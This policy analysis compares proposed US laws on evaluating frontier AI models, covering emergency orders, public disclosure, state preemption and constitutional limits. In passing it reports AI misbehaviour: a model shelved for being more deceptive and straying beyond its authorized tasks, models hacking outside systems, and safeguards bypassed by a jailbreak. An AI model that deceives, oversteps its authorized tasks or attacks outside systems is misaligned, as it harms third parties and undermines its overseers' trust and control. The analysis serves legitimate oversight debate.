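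| Proof | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Roll Call gives no standard | Commerce must persuade the judge, who owes it no deference |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal courts after a final order | General administrative law, presumably | Higher federal courts, presumably |

Suppose evaluators find, ten days before a release, that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen and that a simple jailbreak gets past its safeguards. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a cooperative developer could release the model on schedule. The kill switch bill would probably not apply, because no incident has occurred.

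Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that judged the risk imminent would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue a provisional order the same day. Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the department would then have to prepare a petition and win in court, all within about a week. The developer could argue that nothing was imminent because nobody was yet trying to make the pathogen.

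### The dispute over the draft

Safety advocates objected to the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry", and pointed out that it directs the judge to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The omission may matter less than it seems, since a judge would get to this weighing only after considering an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But listing only the harm from blocking a model could make a cautious judge more reluctant to block one.

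Calvin also argues that Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. The draft would bar any other federal agency or official from suspending a model, and it would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also has an exclusivity rule, and the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Act's emergency section as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But in exchange, the Act gives the Secretary power to act quickly, while Anthropic's draft only lets the department ask a judge.

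Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. The department lifted the controls later that month. Anthropic might well worry about how the same department would use its power to issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act.

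That worry does not justify the whole draft. An impartial judge protects a developer from a politically motivated order, but the imminence requirement can also block a well-founded order against a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, says that government should be able to block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A risk can be significant without being imminent, so the draft would give the government less power than Anthropic recommended, although the policy also warns against heavy-handed regulation.

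An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The new wording could resolve the complaint about state courts, but Stanciuc and Hashim report no specific promise to change the imminence test or the need for a federal court order.

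Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model at once for perhaps 14 days, then requiring a judge's approval to extend the order. The judge would weigh the harm on both sides. The government could then act before a release, and a mistaken order would last two weeks instead of six. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to place a duty of care on AI companies.

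### What the public would learn

The AI Risk Evaluation Act does not require anyone to publish test results. The developer gets the report, and Congress gets a plan that summarizes what the department has learned. Customers might never find out that a model they use did badly. Secrecy is understandable for tests involving weapons, but the bill sets no pass mark, and without one, publicity would be the main pressure on a developer to fix what the testers found. The department could publish a short statement of which risks it tested and whether it had serious concerns, without revealing its methods.

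The FRONTIER Act would make much more public. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the time it deployed the model, including the results of any catastrophic risk assessment under its safety framework. If the developer released the model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publication but would have to send the report to the under secretary. Large developers would also publish a summary and a redacted copy of each yearly audit.

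A developer could redact trade secrets and details that might endanger its security or the public, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. For verifiers' reports, the under secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of a redaction that seemed too broad, and the under secretary would have 30 days to decide. Journalists and outside researchers could not request a review. They also could not get the reports through the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts the reports from it.

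Officials could see verifiers' reports in full, but the provisions on audits are less clear. One clause gives the under secretary access to a redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Congress should make clear that officials get the unredacted audit report.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. About every three months, large developers would also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Both the incident reports and the summaries would be confidential. Congress and the president would receive only anonymized totals of the incidents, once a year starting in January 2028.

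Members of the public, and presumably a developer's employees, could report incidents through the same confidential channel. The under secretary would have to review developers' reports but not these, and the bill would not protect employees whose employer found out they had made a report.

Congress would receive a copy of every emergency order within three days, but the Commerce Secretary would publish only final orders, with redactions, and not provisional ones. A model could therefore be unavailable for up to 45 days without an official public explanation. If the government published a short notice naming the model and the general kind of risk, customers would know why they had lost access, and it would be harder for the government to use the power for some other purpose.

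## The case for and against making evaluation mandatory

On September 29, 2026, the day six companies signed the Accord at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for a bill that would have made evaluation mandatory, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Any one senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, did so, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

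The bill would have given a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before its release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The board would also have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have needed safety plans and would have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Two weeks earlier, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had sought a vote on a separate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

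Cruz said that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". Anthropic's draft, which became public a few weeks later, took a similar approach. Cruz also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". He described AI as a race with China and said that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

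The complaint about haste had some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number, but the subject was not new. In July, Warner had proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which combined mandatory testing before deployment with voluntary incident reporting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

A failed request for unanimous consent is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote. Warner said every member he had talked to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act, but some of them may want a very different bill. Cruz himself was negotiating one on catastrophic risk with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

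### Why companies might test too little

Competition can make a company skip testing it would otherwise do. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. Thorough testing takes six weeks and saves each company an expected $100 million in accident costs, but a company that releases its model six weeks before its rival takes $500 million in sales from that rival.

If both companies test, each is $100 million better off than if neither does. But a company that skips testing while its competitor tests gains $500 million, and the competitor loses $400 million. Each company does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does. A law that makes both companies test before release removes the reward for releasing first.

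A law would be unnecessary in this example if testing saved each company more than $500 million, because both would test anyway. Large customers who insist on safe models and the risk of an embarrassing public accident make testing more worthwhile. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubts that these incentives are enough. In the debate reported by Roll Call, he asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves instead of maximizing shareholder profit.

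The other main argument for mandatory evaluation is that much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its July test. A company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing other people's losses, even if it has no competitors.

Legislators could instead make developers pay for harm after it occurs. Hawley, who also supports mandatory testing before deployment, has proposed making technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability does not require a testing agency, and it gives companies a reason to guard against dangers that regulators have not thought of.

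The legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more than the regulator about the risk, and it usually costs less to administer. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for all the harm they cause, or when victims might never sue them. The damage from an AI catastrophe could easily exceed a developer's assets, and the victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model carried it out. Developers know more than regulators about their models, which favors liability, but one purpose of evaluation is to narrow that gap.

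Voluntary testing can deal with these problems only while companies keep their promises, and companies can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Warner also worries about companies that never make such promises. After Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking abilities, he said he was not sure "every AI company would have been this responsible", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

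### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence that companies restrain themselves appeared the day before the Accord. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

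This was a real sacrifice, and it shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model that fails a test. It may not have been entirely voluntary, though. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so releasing the model could have been illegal if the standard was part of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI still chose the standard and judged whether the model met it.

The decision also concerned release, and a company can keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it. Nor does one good decision show that the company will keep making them. According to the New York Times, executives at the same company had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Mandatory evaluation would matter most when executives were inclined to dismiss such warnings again, or at a company with lower standards.

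The episode also suggests that developers can probably bear a 45-day wait. OpenAI, one of the leading developers, gave up an October release and released a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Delay and competition with China

Cruz has long argued that competition with China calls for light regulation. In 2025 he proposed letting companies seek waivers of up to a decade from federal rules, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). The argument is that if American developers have to wait for evaluators and Chinese developers do not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer.

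A delay matters more when the lead is small. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 20% in 45 days. A delay of that length would help a competitor that was already level, but one that was a year behind would still be about ten and a half months behind.

The delays also need not accumulate if researchers keep working during each evaluation. Every release would come 45 days later than it otherwise would, but the tenth model would be no further behind schedule than the first. This does not hold if the law also stops internal use, or if evaluators have a backlog. A deadline for evaluators would therefore protect competitiveness better than an exemption for developers.

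China also reviews AI services before release. Since August 2023, its rules have required providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The reviews focus largely on political content, so they don't show that Chinese developers test for catastrophic risk. But Chinese companies have remained competitive while complying with the rules.

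The objection is harder to answer for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because it can help people fix them, and holding it back for six weeks leaves those flaws open. Congress could let selected defenders use such a model during the evaluation, as the June executive order already envisages for its "trusted partners".

### Immature tests and neglected resilience

Evaluators can measure hacking ability fairly well but have no settled way to test a model's intentions. A law requiring today's tests could therefore mandate expensive work that proves little, and a certificate could lead people to trust a model they shouldn't.

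The best reply to this objection is to require access and reporting now and wait to set pass marks until the science improves. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley calls "pretty modest", because the Act requires developers to submit to testing but not to pass. It applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, under which a verifier has to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

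Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, would start with rules that the industry thinks it can follow, possibly leading to a certificate like those for quality management. This would avoid writing bad tests into law. But quality-management certificates mostly confirm that a company follows its procedures, which may not detect the danger.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience includes fixing vulnerable software, preparing hospitals for outbreaks and keeping essential services running when computers fail. The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will largely set the pace of its effects.

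Resilience has one large advantage over evaluation, which is that it helps no matter which model causes harm. A hospital with secure systems is better protected against a stolen model, a foreign model, or a model too small for the law to require testing. Resilience is also useful if AI turns out to be less dangerous than people fear. A legislature would be making a serious mistake if it passed an evaluation law and considered the problem solved.

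But resilience takes time to build, and some harms are hard to withstand however well a society prepares. Defenders can also learn from evaluations what to prepare for. If testers find that a new model can take over a certain kind of network, operators can start fixing those networks before the model is released. A law could require evaluators to pass such findings to the people who need them, which the AI Risk Evaluation Act does not do.

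### Political misuse

An administration could use evaluation to punish a company it dislikes, by demanding endless documents, or to favor one it likes, by approving its models quickly. This danger is real. The Commerce Department's export controls in June led Anthropic to cut off everyone's access to two models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

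Trahan concluded that Congress should set lasting standards. This is probably the best answer to the objection, because officials used a power they already had, and a good statute could leave them with less discretion.

The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency procedure exclusive, even for the president. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. But the rule applies only if an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the order. An administration could cite trade or foreign policy instead, and the developer would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

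The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary appoint, without Senate confirmation, the under secretary who licenses the verifiers. Requiring confirmation would make it a little harder to fill the job with a loyalist. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was weighing a further step, an independent regulator to vet AI models with industry input.

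### The advantage to large companies

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that would favor it. The suspicion is understandable because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors that startups cannot. Technology executives have themselves called for regulation (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks.

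Audit costs are unlikely to keep startups out if the law has a high spending threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over 36 months. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of that threshold.

Delay would burden smaller developers more. Google can wait six weeks for an evaluation while its other products earn money, but a company with one model may be unable to pay its staff. Large developers could also hire most of the few competent evaluators. The government could reduce both problems by assigning evaluators itself and prioritizing each company's first covered model.

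### Constitutional limits

A developer could argue that a demand to hand over its model was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotels could be punished for refusing before they had a chance to seek review by a neutral decision-maker.

The Supreme Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales. AI would probably not qualify, because governments have barely regulated it so far. This leaves the AI Risk Evaluation Act vulnerable to a legal challenge, since it imposes daily fines but has no procedure for contesting a request. Congress could fix this by letting developers go to a judge before the fines begin.

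Model weights and training methods are also trade secrets, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given the government data to get its products registered. The Supreme Court treated the data as property but found no taking where the company had known beforehand how the government could use them. A law that told developers in advance who would see their secrets would therefore be legally safer than one that let officials decide. Publishing the secrets would be much harder to defend than testing a model in confidence.

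Mandatory public reports raise a First Amendment issue. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law required the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

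A developer could make the same argument about a report on catastrophic risk. It would have a weak case against having to disclose how often its model completed a hacking test, but a stronger one against having to publish a judgment that its product might kill thousands of people. None of these limits seems to rule out mandatory evaluation, but they are reasons for the law to require facts rather than judgments, keep secrets confidential and give developers access to a judge.

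### Lessons from drugs and aircraft

Supporters of mandatory evaluation often compare AI with medicines and airplanes, which companies cannot sell without government approval. The history of these industries partly supports the comparison but also gives reason for caution.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. At the time, drugs were approved automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the safety data inadequate and asked for more. The German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961 after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the United States had only 17 known cases.

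When Kelsey first objected to thalidomide, she did not know that it caused birth defects. She succeeded because she had the power to make the company wait and used it while the evidence was incomplete. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would give officials a similar power, almost by accident, by letting them keep requesting information.

Even in this case, requiring approval did not protect everyone, because the company had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called investigational use, which required no approval. An AI law that applied only to public release would likewise not cover early access and internal use.

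The Boeing 737 MAX shows how compulsory approval can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft in 2017 but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. A faulty reading from one sensor could cause software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

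The Boeing case is a strong argument against letting a developer's own staff certify its models, and also an argument for protecting workers. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the regulator did not learn of the danger in time. After the crashes, Congress expressly extended the aviation whistleblower statute to employees of aircraft manufacturers. The AI bill's procedure is modeled on that statute.

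Neither the drug industry nor aviation is a close match for AI. Drug regulators can count what happens to patients in a trial, and aircraft engineers understand why a wing breaks. AI evaluators have to judge the risk of disasters that have not happened, in systems that nobody fully understands. That weakens the case for formally certifying that a model is safe, but it is little reason to leave the judgment to the company that wants to sell the model.

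### What the states would give up

A drawback of federal evaluation bills is that their sponsors usually combine them with preemption of state laws. In 2025 Cruz tried to ban state AI regulation without setting comparable federal standards, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 to 1, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Since then, preemption has become part of a bargain in which Congress would override state laws but regulate the industry itself. The Senate draft that Stan described in September includes a duty of care and a power to block models, and it would also override state AI laws.

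The case for the bargain is that developers sell the same models in every state and would otherwise face several sets of reports and audits, and that a state cannot run classified tests. The case against it is that state law is a safeguard if the federal rules are weak or a president declines to enforce them.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft would exempt generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and rules on deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

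The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, and their test results
- outside audits and evaluations, including any approval a developer must obtain
- reporting safety incidents to a state

The bill forbids states to "enforce" the laws it covers as well as to adopt them, and Trahan's office counts the three states' frontier laws among its targets. A state might still argue that "new" exempts laws already in force when Congress acts.

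The bill might not preempt some stricter state rules. California's proposed SB 27, for example, would restrict the use of new models to automate AI research, which is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. A court could still find that it conflicted with the federal scheme. It would be strange if a state could limit what developers do with a model but could not require them to report on it.

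Timing is a more immediate problem. The FRONTIER Act sets no separate date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin on enactment. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and hire an auditor, and longer to retain a licensed verifier. During that year, California could not make a developer publish its framework, and the federal duty to do so would not yet apply. Congress could avoid this gap by having each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

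In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and assessments, and could sue developers for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This would help if the Justice Department ignored a violation. But if the department later filed its own case, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued, so an administration reluctant to enforce the law could stall a state's case by filing its own.

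State whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because its preemption clause covers disclosures and reports "by a developer" and does not mention retaliation against workers. SB 53's anonymous reporting channel is slightly more likely to be preempted, because the monthly updates a company must send an employee could count as a developer's disclosure to "any other person" about how it manages catastrophic risk.

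SB 53's protections would still lose some of their value, because they cover reports of SB 53 violations and many of the law's duties would no longer be enforceable. California's general whistleblower statute would partly make up for this, since it covers reports of federal violations, including violations of the FRONTIER Act.

The June draft is riskier for SB 53's worker protections. A developer could argue that because these protections apply only to frontier developers, they specifically regulate the development of models. Workers could reply that the protections regulate employment. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would at least provide federal protection in exchange.

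| State rule | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks and test results | Displaced | Probably displaced for three years |
| Outside audits | Displaced | Probably displaced for three years |
| Reporting incidents to the state | Displaced | Probably displaced for three years |
| SB 53's ban on retaliation | Probably survives | Unclear |
| General whistleblower laws | Survive | Survive |

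Either bill could settle this without leaving it to the courts by adding one sentence stating that nothing in the act limits state protections for workers who report dangers. This would not add to the patchwork of safety standards that Cruz objects to, because laws against retaliation do not regulate how developers build or test models.
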